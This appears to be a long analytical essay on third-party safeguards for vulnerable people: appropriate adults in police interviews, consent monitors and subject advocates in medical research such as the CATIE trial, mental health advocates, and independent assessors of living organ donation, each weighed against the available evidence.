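Medford and colleagues' ratio of good interventions to bad ones leaves out the occasions when an adult should have spoken and didn't. Farrugia and Gabbert (2019) counted these in *The 'appropriate adult'*. Five police forces supplied transcripts of interviews with mentally disordered suspects in serious cases from 2002 to 2015, and 27 were usable. Twenty concerned murder or attempted murder, and the rest sexual offences. Farrugia and Gabbert used their reading of Code C to mark each point where the adult intervened appropriately, intervened inappropriately or missed a reason to intervene.

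Interviews had an average of 1.04 appropriate interventions, 0.33 inappropriate ones and 7.48 missed ones, or about 28, 9 and 202 in total over the 27 interviews. In five of the nine inappropriate interventions, the adult took over the officer's role, for example by questioning the suspect. Appropriate interventions outnumbered inappropriate ones by about three to one, not far from what Medford and colleagues found, but missed ones outnumbered both together by more than five to one.

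The averages for each type of intervention show where the adults were silent. The table gives the commonest problems, with approximate totals.

| What happened in the interview | Adult intervened | Adult missed it |
|---|---|---|
| The officer challenged the suspect inappropriately | 0 | 38 |
| The suspect misunderstood a question or needed it clarified | 4 | 32 |
| The suspect was distressed or unwell and the officer did not acknowledge it | 5 | 30 |
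| The suspect was guessing at answers | 0 | 20 |
| The interview was too long or the suspect did not get a break | 1 | 18 |
| The suspect needed a check or reminder about legal rights | 2 | 17 |
| The officer led the suspect or suggested answers | 0 | 16 |

The adults occasionally told the officer that a suspect was upset or hadn't understood. They never objected to the officer's own questions, although they should have on more than 50 occasions. This fits the wording of the Code, which gives the adult explicit permission to help with understanding but not to challenge the questioner. Officers made more than one inappropriate challenge per interview with an appropriate adult, and usually a lawyer, in the room, which counts somewhat against the idea that the adult's presence is enough to restrain the police. They might have made more with neither present, but the study had no such interviews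 to compare.

The number of missed interventions depends on judgement. A second coder, a serving police officer, checked about a quarter of the interviews and agreed with 95 per cent of the coding, so the scheme was at least consistent. But a transcript does not show a reassuring look or a hand on the arm. Lawyers attended 23 of the 27 interviews, and some adults may have reasonably left it to the lawyer to object. The records also did not show which adults were trained volunteers and which were relatives.

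The selection of cases may matter more, because Farrugia and Gabbert included only interviews in which the suspect gave the police an account. If an appropriate adult had helped a suspect understand the right to silence and the suspect had then used it, the interview would have been excluded. The sample may therefore leave out some of the adults' best work, though this seems very unlikely to change the overall picture.

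Researchers found appropriate adults similarly silent in 50 more recent interviews, which specialist officers from three forces conducted in high-stakes cases between January 2016 and December 2019. The suspects were children or had mental health problems, learning disabilities or physical disabilities. Half of the interviews had an interview manager, who plans and oversees the questioning. The researchers judged that the suspect needed the appropriate adult's help at some point in every interview, most of all with welfare. The adults typically did nothing, and when they did step in where it was needed, their help was inadequate. They missed more opportunities to help in the 25 interviews that had a manager, possibly because forces use managers in longer and more complicated cases. In those interviews, the managers also missed every opportunity that the adults missed.

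### Children's interviews now

University of Nottingham researchers reviewed 51 interviews with children. In 29, the appropriate adult was a relative or carer. Two of these adults intervened helpfully, both times over the child's welfare. One, the father of a 12-year-old who was shaking and visibly upset, asked his son whether he wanted to stop. Two others supplied information that the police could use as evidence. Another two apologised to the officer for behaviour that the child was denying or describing differently. One more tried to intervene, but the officer cut them off and the lawyer did not object.

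Officers frequently repeated questions or asked leading ones, but no relative challenged an unfair question. In more than ten of the interviews with a relative, the officer explained the caution badly or failed to check that the child understood it, or the child's answer showed a misunderstanding. No relative intervened at these points. Parents can hardly be expected to know the rules of police interviewing, and giving them this role causes difficulties beyond what they say in the interview. But adults from outside the family also never challenged the questioning, or checked whether a child understood the caution when this was in doubt.

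Roger Evans's 1993 study of juveniles' interviews found that a quarter of relatives intervened, and those who did were as likely to be unsupportive as supportive. The studies' samples are too small and too different to show a trend. However, over three decades, researchers looking at children and adults, and at minor and serious offences, have repeatedly found that appropriate adults say little, which is better evidence than any one study provides.

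An adult who stays silent can still help the child. Many children told the Nottingham researchers that having a parent there made custody less frightening, and one said it would have been "much worse" without his mum. A calmer child may also give a more accurate account, though the researchers did not test this.

### When the police do not call anyone

If the police interview a vulnerable man without an appropriate adult and he confesses, his lawyer can ask the trial judge to exclude the confession. Under section 76 of PACE, the judge must exclude it unless the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that it did not result from oppression, or from something said or done that was likely to make it unreliable. The prosecution cannot meet this burden by showing that the confession is true. Section 78 is broader and more discretionary, allowing the judge to exclude any evidence that would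 make the proceedings too unfair.

Neither section mentions appropriate adults. Dehaghani explains that the breach of Code C is therefore not enough, and the defence has to connect it to unreliability or unfairness. In *Lewis*, the Court of Appeal accepted that the police had questioned the suspect without an appropriate adult but was not convinced that this made his confession unreliable. The court considered section 78 of little relevance.

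The court in *Lewis* also considered section 77, which provides a weaker remedy. When the case against a "mentally handicapped" defendant depends wholly or substantially on a confession made without an independent person present, the judge must warn the jury to take special care. The court held that the conviction did not depend on the confession to that extent and that a solicitor could count as the independent person. But Code C does not allow someone acting as a solicitor to also be the appropriate adult, because the roles differ. The police can therefore break the Code by relying on a solicitor in place of an appropriate adult, and the court may still treat the solicitor as enough protection.

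Judges have sometimes shown more sympathy for the police than for the suspect. In *Glaves*, Mr Justice Owen said it was "not always easy" for officers to remember every item of the Code. In *Beeres*, the court admitted the confession of a woman who was quite drunk when arrested and then had less than the eight hours' rest the Code requires. The courts are not consistent, however. In *Weekes*, the judges thought fairness required an older person to support the young suspect.

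Excluding evidence is a reasonable remedy for an unreliable confession, but it is a weak way to make the police call appropriate adults, because most cases never reach court. In those that do, the defence has to notice that no appropriate adult was called, and the judge has to find that this mattered.

### Whose interests the role serves

Dehaghani takes this remedy as a sign of the role's real purpose. Courts ask whether the evidence is sound, and custody officers mainly ask whether anyone will challenge it later. An appropriate adult who sits silently through the interview may satisfy both. The police can then show that they complied with the Code, even though the suspect may have had no help. The adult's presence could even count against the suspect by making a poor interview look fair.

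Protecting evidence also protects suspects, because an unreliable confession does most harm to the person who made it, as it did to the three youths in the Confait case. Officers who worry about losing their evidence also have a selfish reason to call an appropriate adult, which may work better than an appeal to the suspect's welfare. Suspects should have no objection to the adult's purpose as the Court of Appeal has described it, which is to reduce the risk of unreliable information by seeing that the interview is fair and helping with communication.

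The reply is right about most of what happens in the interview room. In Farrugia and Gabbert's study, about a third of the missed interventions involved leading questions, guessing or misunderstood questions, all of which threaten the evidence as well as the suspect. An adult who stays silent at these points therefore fails to protect either, and the argument about purpose is not a reason to stay silent.

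But evidence is only part of what a suspect has at stake. A child who spends 15 hours in a cell before the police drop his case needs company and a proper explanation, and reliable evidence gives him neither. The University of Nottingham researchers also note that what a child says in the interview often decides whether the police charge him, drop the case or divert him from court. He needs help deciding whether to answer at all, even if everything he would say is true. Dehaghani is right about this. The courts have at times recognised this wider purpose, as when Lord Justice Moses, in a 2013 case about extending the safeguard to 17-year-olds, called the appropriate adult "a gateway to a young person's access to justice".

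Uncertainty about the purpose of the role affects what appropriate adults do. Dehaghani discusses research by Harriet Pierpoint, who found that many volunteers supporting young suspects checked that the suspect understood the questions and had eaten and rested. Some also talked through the alleged offence with the suspect, hoping to prevent more crime, which the law sets as an aim for everyone working in youth justice. An adult who does this assumes that the suspect is guilty and may push him towards confessing, and legal privilege would not protect the conversation.

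Dehaghani would rebuild the role around effective participation, so that the suspect can follow the interview and take part in it. She wants the new guidance to be based in statute, treat children and adults separately, and draw on the United Nations conventions on children's rights and on disability. She admits that the disability convention would not cover a suspect who is vulnerable for another reason, such as bereavement. The independence of the support would also be in doubt if the police had to provide it.

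The Nottingham researchers propose a more practical division of labour, in which parents would stay to comfort the child and someone with specialist training would make sure the process was fair. They think lawyers could do some of this work but will rarely stay for the whole detention. Training alone may not be enough, because the adults from outside the family were just as quiet about unfair questions. The government could also amend the Code to give appropriate adults the same permission solicitors have to challenge improper questions. That would cost almost nothing and would at least make clear to a nervous parent or volunteer that they are allowed to interrupt.

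## Consent monitors and subject advocates in medical research

Under Code C, the appropriate adult should help a suspect understand, but the code includes no method for checking whether they do. This problem has received more attention in American research ethics, because a medical study generally cannot go ahead without valid consent.

In 1978 a national commission on research ethics, which Congress had set up four years earlier, recommended that institutional review boards sometimes check on consent by sending representatives to watch researchers recruit people, interview participants and go through the consent forms (Faden, Lewis and Rimer, *Monitoring Informed Consent Procedures*, 1980). Boards would decide when to do this, but the commission had high-risk studies particularly in mind. The federal health department included the idea in draft regulations in August 1979. The present regulation,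 45 CFR 46.109, gives boards the authority to observe the consent process or have a third party observe it, but does not require them to do so.

Boards had mostly concentrated on paperwork. Faden and colleagues cite a national survey in which boards most often asked researchers to change the consent form, and these changes did not make the forms more complete or easier to read. Faden and colleagues were still wary of direct observation because it could intrude on research and inconvenience participants.

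In December 1998 another federal body, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, reported on research with people whose mental disorders might affect their decisions. It accepted that a diagnosis does not by itself show a lack of capacity, but recommended an independent assessment of capacity for studies above minimal risk (*Consent process honed for mentally challenged*, a research trade press article). Some psychiatric researchers thought this would discriminate against their patients and delay research. *Enrolling decisionally incapacitated subjects in neuropsychiatric research* (Fins and Miller, 2000) offered a compromise that relied on subject advocates.

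### A monitored consent conversation

The University of California, Los Angeles, has a published procedure for consent monitors that lets the review board send a member of the university's quality improvement staff or any other qualified person. The monitor must know the general rules on consent and the requirements of the particular study, and has five duties.

Suppose a man with depression is considering a trial in which a computer will randomly assign him to a new drug or a placebo. The monitor listens to the conversation between him, the researcher and any family members who take part. She also watches how they communicate, for example whether the researcher hurries past the side effects or the man keeps looking at his wife before he answers.

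The monitor should be ready to ask her own questions, and UCLA wants these to be open-ended and to take some thought. A compliant participant will say yes when asked whether he understands that he might get a placebo, even if he doesn't understand. If the monitor instead asks how the researchers will choose his pills, he may reply that the doctor will pick whatever suits him best, which shows that he has misunderstood the trial.

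The monitor writes down the questions, the answers and how the man reached his decision. Then she, the researcher and the man consider whether he should join the study, take more time to think, or stay out. In this example, the researcher would presumably explain the random assignment again first. Afterwards, the monitor reviews her observations with the researcher, gives more training if needed and sends the board a summary.

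UCLA's procedure sets no pass mark for understanding and has no rule for what happens if the three of them disagree. One of them is the researcher, who wants to enrol participants. The monitor's influence therefore comes largely from her report, because the board can suspend the study. Her open questions are still an improvement on asking the researcher how it went. Solomon, Mozersky and colleagues, in *Perceived barriers to assessing understanding and appreciation of informed consent*, note that researchers and participants often overestimate how much participants have understood, and that even experts disagree when judging capacity.

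### Witnesses who only sign

An impartial witness is easily confused with a monitor but has a much smaller job. E6(R3), the 2025 version of the international guideline on good clinical practice, requires a witness independent of the trial to attend the whole consent discussion when the participant cannot read. The witness then signs the form to confirm that the researcher explained the study accurately, that the participant apparently understood, and that consent was free. The witness does not have to question the participant, so in the invented example an honest witness could have signed after watching the man nod.

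American practice is looser. US regulations and some state laws also refer to witnesses, but according to the Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP, 2016), the federal rules do not define the purpose of the witness's signature, and consent forms usually don't either. Some forms call for the signature of someone who took no part in the consent process.

Faden and colleagues examined 199 consent forms from 1976 to 1979 at the Johns Hopkins Oncology Center to see who had signed as the witness. Of the forms, 83 per cent had a witness signature. Among these witnesses, 27 per cent were the physician who had asked for consent, 36 per cent were other hospital staff, mostly nurses, and at most 37 per cent were clearly or possibly outsiders. The figures are old and come from one centre, but they show how easily a witness requirement can be met without an independent witness.

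Some ethics committees ask more of a witness. In *Linguistic and Cultural Challenges in Communication and Translation*, a study of US-sponsored HIV prevention research abroad, one interviewee described asking an educated witness at the end of the discussion whether the candidate had understood. On three or four occasions the witness said no, and the researcher did not enrol the person. So a witness can stop an enrolment if the researcher asks whether the candidate understood and accepts the answer. It is much less clear how these witnesses judged understanding, or how often they were right.

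*Strengths and weaknesses of guideline approaches to safeguard voluntary informed consent* quotes the 2013 text of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research. If the patient depends on the physician or might agree under duress, the code requires someone completely independent to seek consent. This replaces the person asking instead of adding a third party. It should help a patient who can't say no to her own doctor, though the new person may explain the study just as badly.

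### The research subject advocate

A board that uses its power to observe consent usually sends a monitor for a particular study. In 2000 the National Center for Research Resources, then part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), required the clinical research centres it funded to create a more permanent role, the research subject advocate. The model came partly from Duke University, where Wajeeh Bajwa had provided similar services since 1998, according to *Are research subject advocates the future*.

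The centres filled these posts quickly. Over 90 per cent of the 79 centres had appointed an advocate by the time the National Center for Research Resources wrote *Research Subject Advocates at General Clinical Research Centers*, shortly before April 2002. Its first example of an advocate's duties is acting as an unbiased observer of consent when the participant or the researcher asks for one. Most of the other examples concern running studies, such as helping researchers plan safety monitoring and making sure they follow the approved protocol and report serious side effects and conflicts of interest. The head of the centre's grant decided the advocate's duties and was also the advocate's boss.

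Observing consent only on request has the same weakness as providing a lawyer only on request. Careful researchers are probably the most likely to ask for an observer.

*Human subject protection gets a boost with research advocates* (2003) describes Susan Margitic's work as a subject advocate at Wake Forest University. She watched researchers and their staff obtain consent, but she also reviewed the safety of each proposed study, read reports of side effects and ran workshops for researchers. If a drug might damage the kidneys, for example, researchers had to specify in the study plan which blood test result would lead them to reduce the dose or stop the drug. This protects participants even if they understood the consent form poorly, and it may well do more for them than having someone observe the consent process.

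By 2010 the NIH had moved to a new programme of research centres, and a taskforce surveyed what had become of the advocates. Rhonda Kost, the advocate at Rockefeller University since 2001, led the work. *Research subject advocacy* reports replies from 45 advocacy programmes at 43 centres. Ten observed consent, and 11 served participants directly. Of the 28 programmes that evaluated their work, 24 did so qualitatively, so there was little evidence on whether advocates changed what happened to participants.

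Since then, the role has developed differently at different institutions. The advocate at the Mayo Clinic is independent of the research team and takes questions and complaints from participants or anyone worried about them. At the University of New Mexico, the participant advocate offers researchers help with regulatory documents, consent forms and safety plans. Indiana's research institute, the Indiana CTSI, has combined advocacy with ethics advice and training, and offers confidential consultations to researchers, administrators and leaders. Of the three, only Mayo's advocate seems much like someone a frightened participant could turn to.

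Consent at these centres could still be improved. *What research participants say about their research experiences* covers 5,045 people who answered a survey between 2022 and 2024. Between 85 and 95 per cent felt that staff respected and listened to them, but only 60 per cent felt that the consent process had fully prepared them. Only 18 per cent of those who received the survey replied, and dissatisfied participants may have been more or less likely to reply than others.

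### The CATIE trial

The fullest test of subject advocates took place in the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE), which compared antipsychotic drugs in 1,493 people with schizophrenia at 57 sites in the United States. The National Institute of Mental Health sponsored the trial, which began in 1999, soon after the bioethics commission's report. Participants could stay in for 18 months and change drugs along the way, so someone who understood the trial on the first day might later become too ill to judge whether to remain in it.

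CATIE had a separate safeguard for each stage. For entry, staff used the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research, a structured interview with scored questions about the study. Participants had to score at least 16 out of 26 for understanding before the trial could assign them a drug. Scott Stroup, one of the trial's leaders, said in *Competency tool not excessively burdensome* (2006) that the researchers had deliberately set the threshold low and left the final decision to the physician. The interview took about 20 minutes once staff were used to it, and 30 per cent of investigators called it a significant burden.

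The interview excluded fewer than 5 per cent of candidates. Stroup concluded that investigators had already chosen people who could understand, and that the interview "really wasn't necessary" for screening out the incompetent. He may be right, but the investigators knew that every candidate would be interviewed, and they might have chosen less carefully otherwise.

For the later stage, each participant had a subject advocate, ideally a relative, friend, caregiver or case manager. Many people with schizophrenia have few such contacts, so some sites recruited volunteers from local advocacy groups. The advocate was supposed to attend the consent discussion, understand the risks and benefits, and learn why the person wanted to join. If investigators later suspected that the person had lost capacity, they could ask the advocate whether it was reasonable to keep them in the study.

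It is unclear whether the advocate could withdraw people from the trial or only make recommendations. Susan Delano, who oversaw review boards for New York State's mental health research, said in *Creative suggestions for getting consent from decisionally impaired* (2006) that advocates could withdraw people in certain circumstances, for instance if the balance of risk and benefit changed substantially. Stroup described investigators consulting the advocate, which suggests that the advocate could only make recommendations. His account is probably the better guide because he helped to run the trial.

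Participants seldom lost the capacity to consent, which was the situation the advocates were there for. In *Longitudinal consent-related abilities among research participants with schizophrenia*, Stroup, Appelbaum and colleagues (2011) followed the scores of more than 1,100 participants, whom staff interviewed again after 6 months, after 18 months and whenever they stopped a drug. According to *Most schizophrenia patients able to consent* (2011), 24 per cent got noticeably worse, 20 per cent got better and the rest hardly changed. Only 4 per cent, or about 45 people, fell below the entry threshold. That is fewer than one per site, so most advocates can never have had to advise on such a participant.

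Those 45 tended to have started with borderline scores, poorer cognition and more severe symptoms, and people whose symptoms worsened also lost more understanding. Researchers could therefore give advocates only to the participants most likely to need one. The 4 per cent may be an underestimate, since the analysis left out nearly 400 of the 1,493, and people who were deteriorating may have been harder to follow.

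Staff mostly liked the advocates but didn't think they made much difference. In a survey that Stroup describes, about a third of respondents thought advocates had helped to keep people in the study, and somewhat more than a third thought they had improved participants' autonomy. Most respondents saw no effect on either, and almost none saw harm. Retention is an odd thing to credit to an advocate, because researchers want participants to stay and an advocate should sometimes tell them that a participant ought to leave. The respondents were also judging other people's autonomy, so a survey of the participants would have been more informative.

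### Judging a safeguard that people rarely need

Stroup thought in 2011 that repeated interviews and advocates might be more than a low-risk study needs, and CATIE used approved drugs at approved doses. Delano considered the same arrangement a good model for other institutions. The trial's results cannot really settle this disagreement, because if an advocate is there for the one participant in 25 who loses capacity, the other 24 will show no benefit even if the advocate is excellent.

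A randomised comparison would have to be very large. Suppose that 1 per cent of participants without advocates would stay in a trial after it had stopped being good for them, and that advocates would halve this rate. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 9,400 is more than six times the number CATIE enrolled.

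Cheaper studies could still provide some evidence. Researchers could look only at cases in which participants lost capacity, and find out whether anyone consulted the advocate and what happened next. They could also record consent conversations and count missed interventions, as Farrugia and Gabbert did with police interviews. Or a review board could stage conversations in which an actor plays a participant with a serious misunderstanding, and see how many monitors notice. Unlike CATIE's published percentages, these methods would at least distinguish a third party who was rarely needed from one who was needed and did nothing.

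Whether a rarely used safeguard is worth the effort depends partly on the risk of the trial. Finding an outside volunteer for someone with no close family takes time, and in a low-risk trial that time might be better spent on the few people with borderline scores. In a trial of a dangerous new treatment, even a very small chance that someone stays in the trial without understanding it could justify an advocate for everyone.

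### Does an independent explainer help?

Helping participants understand the study is the easier part of the third party's job to test, because every consent conversation involves understanding. Benson and colleagues tested this with psychiatric patients in 1988 and found that those taught by a neutral educator from outside the research team understood more about how the studies worked. In a 2004 review in *JAMA*, Flory and Emanuel found that videos and better consent forms had helped only to a limited extent. Longer individual conversations seemed to work best, whether participants had them with one of the researchers or with someone neutral. This supports extra conversation but does not show that the person talking needs to be independent.

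*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 interventions from randomised trials published up to September 2010. Extended discussion significantly improved understanding in three of six cases. The average gain across four pooled trials is reported as 0.53 standard deviations in the abstract but 1.03 in the results section. The smaller figure would move an average participant to about the 70th percentile of people who had the ordinary explanation, and the larger one to about the 85th. Either gain would be worthwhile, but the small number of trials and the discrepancy between the figures are reasons for caution.

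The individual trials show who was doing the explaining. The table gives average scores for understanding from that review.

| Extra help | Participants | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call from an oncology nurse | 230 cancer patients | 66% | 83% |
| Full disclosure by physicians under a uniform procedure | 57 cancer patients | 62% | 74% |
| Further talk with the enrolling physician | 113 patients with HIV | 60% | 63% (not significant) |
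| Group discussion with a study nurse instead of individual counselling | 118 parents in India | 73% | 73% |
| Staff read the form aloud with a relative or caregiver present | 136 elderly patients with Parkinson's disease | 48% | 52% |
| Neutral facilitator at the meeting with the investigator | 227 psychiatric patients and healthy volunteers | 82% | 81% (not significant) |

Most of the extra help came from people connected with the study or the patient's care. The trial in the last row comes closest to testing an independent third party, and the result was disappointing. Stiles and colleagues (2001), in *Improving Understanding of Research Consent Disclosures Among Persons With Mental Illness*, recruited people with schizophrenia, people with depression and a comparison group waiting for jury duty in Florida. All of them heard about an imaginary trial of an imaginary drug, petrinone. Half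 had a facilitator, who said she was there to help them understand. After each of the form's 13 sections, she stopped the reading, asked the person for the main points and invited questions.

The facilitator did roughly what one would want a third party to do, but overall it made no difference. People with depression and the potential jurors did slightly better on a multiple-choice test with the facilitator than without her, while people with schizophrenia did worse. Stiles and colleagues suggest that an extra person and repeated interruptions may have confused them. The difference between the groups barely reached statistical significance, and the same research assistant was the facilitator every time, so it would be rash to conclude that third parties confuse people with schizophrenia.

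Testing people and going back over their mistakes did seem to help. Participants without a facilitator who got any question wrong heard the relevant parts of the form again and then retook the test, up to twice. Their average score rose from 12.3 to 14.6 out of 15, and by the end all but 6 of the 36 people with schizophrenia had full marks. Some of this gain surely came from practice, because the questions were the same each time, and nobody retook the test without the extra explanation. The researcher can test people and review their mistakes alone, so a third party might be more useful for insisting that this happens than for explaining the study again.

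The independence of a third party should matter more when someone has a reason to slant the explanation or press for consent. Nobody in the petrinone study had such a reason, because there was no drug to take and no real trial to recruit for. Stiles and colleagues also excluded ten people with signs of cognitive impairment from the analysis. The experiment was therefore a fair test of explaining a trial to people who were mostly able to follow, but it hardly tested whether a third party can protect people from a determined recruiter.

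In a small trial included in the review, Bickmore and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding between people who went through a consent form with a human and those who did so with an interactive computer character. Among participants with adequate health literacy, both groups did better than people who read the form alone. The main comparison had only 18 participants, and the software dates from 2009.

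### Understanding more and deciding differently

If people agree to research because they misunderstand it, a better explanation should lead some of them to refuse. Misunderstanding is common. A review of work from 1961 to 2006, cited by Nishimura and colleagues, found that about half of patients and participants understood random assignment, 47 per cent understood that taking part was voluntary and 44 per cent knew they could withdraw.

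Yet enrolment mostly stays the same. Nishimura and colleagues report that it improved or did not change in all but one of the trials that recruited for a real study and tracked enrolment. Phone calls from a nurse, which Aaronson and colleagues tested in 1996, raised understanding by 17 percentage points without reducing enrolment. The exception was a 1986 trial by Simes and colleagues, in which cancer patients whose physicians told them everything about the study understood more but were less likely to join.

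By contrast, several studies up to 1998 suggested that people with more information and more time to reflect were somewhat less likely to consent, according to an older review by Edwards summarised in *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies*. The added time may matter as much as the information, because someone who can go home and think is also away from the researcher.

The steady enrolment should reassure investigators about recruitment, as Nishimura and colleagues think, but it is less reassuring about consent. Perhaps most people had a sound reason to join despite gaps in their knowledge, such as trust in a doctor who deserved it. Or they may have decided before the explanation began and learned the facts without reconsidering. The overall rate could also stay steady while individual decisions changed, if a clearer explanation put off one patient who had expected a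 cure and persuaded another who had feared being a guinea pig. To find out, researchers would have to record each person's inclination before the explanation and their decision afterwards, with and without a third party.

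## Patient advocates and assessors who can stop a procedure

A consent monitor who sees a researcher rush through the side effects with a patient can usually do little more than report it. A detained patient in an English psychiatric hospital can have an advocate who reads his notes and argues his case to his psychiatrist, but the psychiatrist can overrule the advocate. Assessors have more influence over some surgery, which cannot lawfully go ahead until an authority has considered their report. In the UK, a surgeon who takes a kidney from a living donor without outside approval commits an offence.

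### What advocates may see, ask and challenge

An independent mental health advocate helps a patient understand which part of the Mental Health Act 1983 applies to him, what treatment the hospital proposes and why, and how he can challenge it. The advocate can meet him in private, question the staff who treat him, and read his records if he agrees. If he lacks the capacity to agree, whoever holds the records decides whether the advocate should see them. She can speak for him at meetings and help him appeal to a tribunal, but she cannot discharge him or stop an injection. Many patients who qualify for an advocate never have one, which Parliament hopes to change with the Mental Health Act 2025.

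A patient advocate normally follows the patient's instructions. If he wants weekend leave, she asks for it, even if she privately thinks he is too ill to go.

An independent mental capacity advocate, by contrast, represents someone who cannot make the decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the health service must instruct one before giving serious medical treatment to a patient who lacks capacity and has no family or friends whom it would be appropriate to consult. A public body must also instruct one before placing such a person in hospital for more than 28 days or in a care home for more than eight weeks. Both duties have an exception for emergencies.

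Suppose doctors want to amputate the leg of a woman with advanced dementia and no relatives. The advocate can see her in private and read the relevant records. He tries to find out what she would have wanted, asks which alternatives the doctors have considered, and can seek another medical opinion. The doctors must take his report into account but can still decide to operate. If he thinks they are wrong, he can complain or try to bring the case before the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who lack capacity.

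### Being heard and being treated differently

*The Right to Be Heard* (Newbigging, Ridley and colleagues, 2012), a University of Central Lancashire study, is the fullest evaluation of mental health advocates in England. It covered eight areas. In a paper on the same research, Newbigging, Machin and colleagues report interviews and focus groups with 289 people, including patients, advocates and staff.

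Patients were highly satisfied, and most felt they had benefited. They valued having someone who was on their side in a frightening place and could explain their rights. Yet a patient on a rehabilitation unit said of her advocate's work, "It's not changed anything that's happening here at all". She still felt better, because people now treated her as a human being.

Some patients did get different treatment. Staff on a psychiatric intensive care ward had regularly restrained a woman and medicated her by force. She explained through her advocate why she was getting so angry. After staff discussed it with her, they no longer needed to restrain her, and she moved to an ordinary ward. A young asylum seeker who had stopped speaking wrote notes for his advocate to read out, and eventually negotiated a change from injections to tablets. In another case, nurses ignored a patient's dietary needs until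 the advocate raised them, although the advocate said the patient had already told the nurses the same thing.

The last example is the most telling, because the advocate added no new information or argument and the nurses only had to listen. But such accounts were uncommon. Advocates found it especially hard to help patients negotiate over medication, and a significant minority of patients thought advocates could not influence the service at all. One patient in a secure unit said that when an advocate won something for patients, the patients suffered for it weeks later.

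The study also lists acceptance of the status quo as an outcome of advocacy. One patient said her advocate had made her realise what the doctors and nurses expected of her. She stopped asking the nurses when patients would get some fresh air, and agreed with things she thought were wrong so that she could leave sooner. The advice may have been shrewd, but her response was also compliance in the psychologists' sense, and a satisfaction survey could easily record it as a success.

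Many staff misunderstood the role. Psychiatrists complained of advocates who kept pressing for leave after the team had explained that it was not in the patient's interest, although pressing for what the patient wants is the advocate's job. One social worker, by contrast, had expected advocates to demand files and harass the doctors constantly, and was disappointed that they didn't.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how often these changes would have happened anyway. Some patients believed that an advocate had got them out of hospital sooner, but nobody had compared lengths of stay with and without one. The services' records were also too poor for the researchers to work out whether advocacy was worth its cost. They recommended collecting figures on appeals, unlawful detentions and changes in treatment. *‘When you haven’t got much of a voice’* (Newbigging, Ridley and colleagues,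 2014) is a journal version of the same evaluation, so it adds no independent evidence.

The satisfaction still matters, because a hospital can treat many detained patients without their consent, and a fair hearing is worth having even if the answer is no. But satisfaction is weak evidence that an advocate can protect a patient from a decision staff have already made.

### Lawyers at admission hearings

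An advocate on a ward mostly has to persuade the people whose decision she is questioning, while a lawyer at a hearing can at least argue in front of someone else. In *The Effect of Legal Counsel on Admissions to a State Mental Hospital*, Wenger and Fletcher (1969) observed 81 hearings in the United States on whether to admit someone to a mental hospital. Most people had no lawyer, and roughly nine in ten of those were admitted, compared with about a quarter of the few who had one.

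The difference is very large, but nobody assigned the lawyers at random. People who hire a lawyer probably have more money, more support at home and a stronger wish to stay out of hospital. They may also be less ill, since finding a lawyer takes some organisation. Wenger and Fletcher tried to control for this by rating how well each person met the legal standard for admission, and the association remained. But they based their ratings on the same hearings, where a good lawyer can make a client look saner or keep him from saying something damaging. The ratings may therefore reflect the lawyer's skill as well as the person's condition.

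For *Psychiatric Expertise in Civil Commitment*, Poythress (1978) taught lawyers in Texas how to challenge psychiatric evidence at commitment hearings, then compared them with untrained lawyers. The trained lawyers behaved much like the others in court, apparently because they still thought their job was to help sick people get treatment.

Stapleton and Teitelbaum (*In Defense of Youth*, 1972) solved the selection problem in a different kind of hearing by offering lawyers at random to boys facing delinquency charges in two American cities. The lawyers won more dismissals in one city but not in the other, where the juvenile court was less receptive to adversarial argument. So a lawyer can change the result, though probably by much less than the 1969 figures suggest, and the effect depends heavily on the court's willingness to listen.

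### How a living donation gets approved

In living organ donation, the third party reports to an authority whose approval the surgeon needs. The Human Tissue Authority (HTA), which regulates organs and tissue, decides these cases for the whole UK, although Scotland has its own similar legislation. *HTA Policy for the assessment of living organ donation cases* (2023), a revision that staff put to the HTA's board that June, sets out the procedure.

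If a woman wants to give a kidney to her brother, the doctor responsible for her care must first refer the case. The referral must state that she is healthy enough to donate, that she has had the information she needs to understand the consequences and, as a matter of policy, that she has capacity. She also signs a declaration that nobody is paying or rewarding her.

An independent assessor then interviews her and her brother separately, as the law requires. The authority also wants a joint interview so that the assessor can see how they behave together. The assessor must have no connection with either of them that might raise doubts about the assessor's impartiality, and cannot be the person who explained the operation to her.

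The assessor reports any evidence of duress, coercion or reward, and any difficulty communicating and how they overcame it. The assessor must also name whoever explained the risks, and report whether the sister can understand the operation and her right to change her mind at any time before it. Unlike a mental health advocate, the assessor does not argue for what the sister wants.

Finally, the authority decides. Its staff handle most cases, but a panel of at least three board members must decide if the donor is a child or an adult without capacity, if the donation is part of an exchange between several pairs, or if the organ will go to a stranger. The board has also chosen to decide some other cases itself, such as when a tenant offers a kidney to an unrelated landlord. The Human Tissue Authority dealt with every case within its time limits in 2024/25, according to its *Annual report and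 accounts 2024/25* (2025). The limits are five working days for ordinary cases and ten for those that go to a panel.

To approve a donation, the authority must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the donor has consented and that there is no reward. It can refuse without proof of coercion if it has a concern that it cannot resolve. But the policy tells staff to take independent legal advice whenever they are inclined to refuse because consent may not be free, and no directly relevant case law exists to guide them. They need no such advice to approve. Caution about refusing is understandable when a wrong refusal could leave someone on dialysis for years, but it makes approval easier than refusal.

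### The American donor advocate

In the United States, federal rules require every hospital that transplants organs from living donors to provide an independent living donor advocate or advocate team. The advocate must not be routinely involved in transplants, and must understand how families can pressure a donor. The advocate must also protect the donor's interests, respect the donor's decision, and ensure that the decision is informed and free from coercion.

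These duties usually fit together, but they conflict when a mother insists on giving part of her liver to her son and the advocate thinks her family has left her no choice. The federal rules give the advocate no explicit veto and do not settle what happens next, so hospitals set their own policies, and only some treat the advocate's objection as final. A donor's protection may therefore depend on which hospital treats the recipient. *A National Survey of Independent Living Donor Advocates* (Steel et al., 2012), which covered 120 advocates, found considerable variation in how hospitals chose and trained them, what they did and how they responded to ethical problems.

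### What the power to stop adds

The main advantage of required approval is that a procedure should not go ahead if people do nothing. A kidney donor's operation should not take place until someone has interviewed the donor, so the hospital has a strong reason to arrange the interview and answer the assessor's questions. By contrast, if a ward forgets to tell a patient about advocates, his treatment goes ahead without one.

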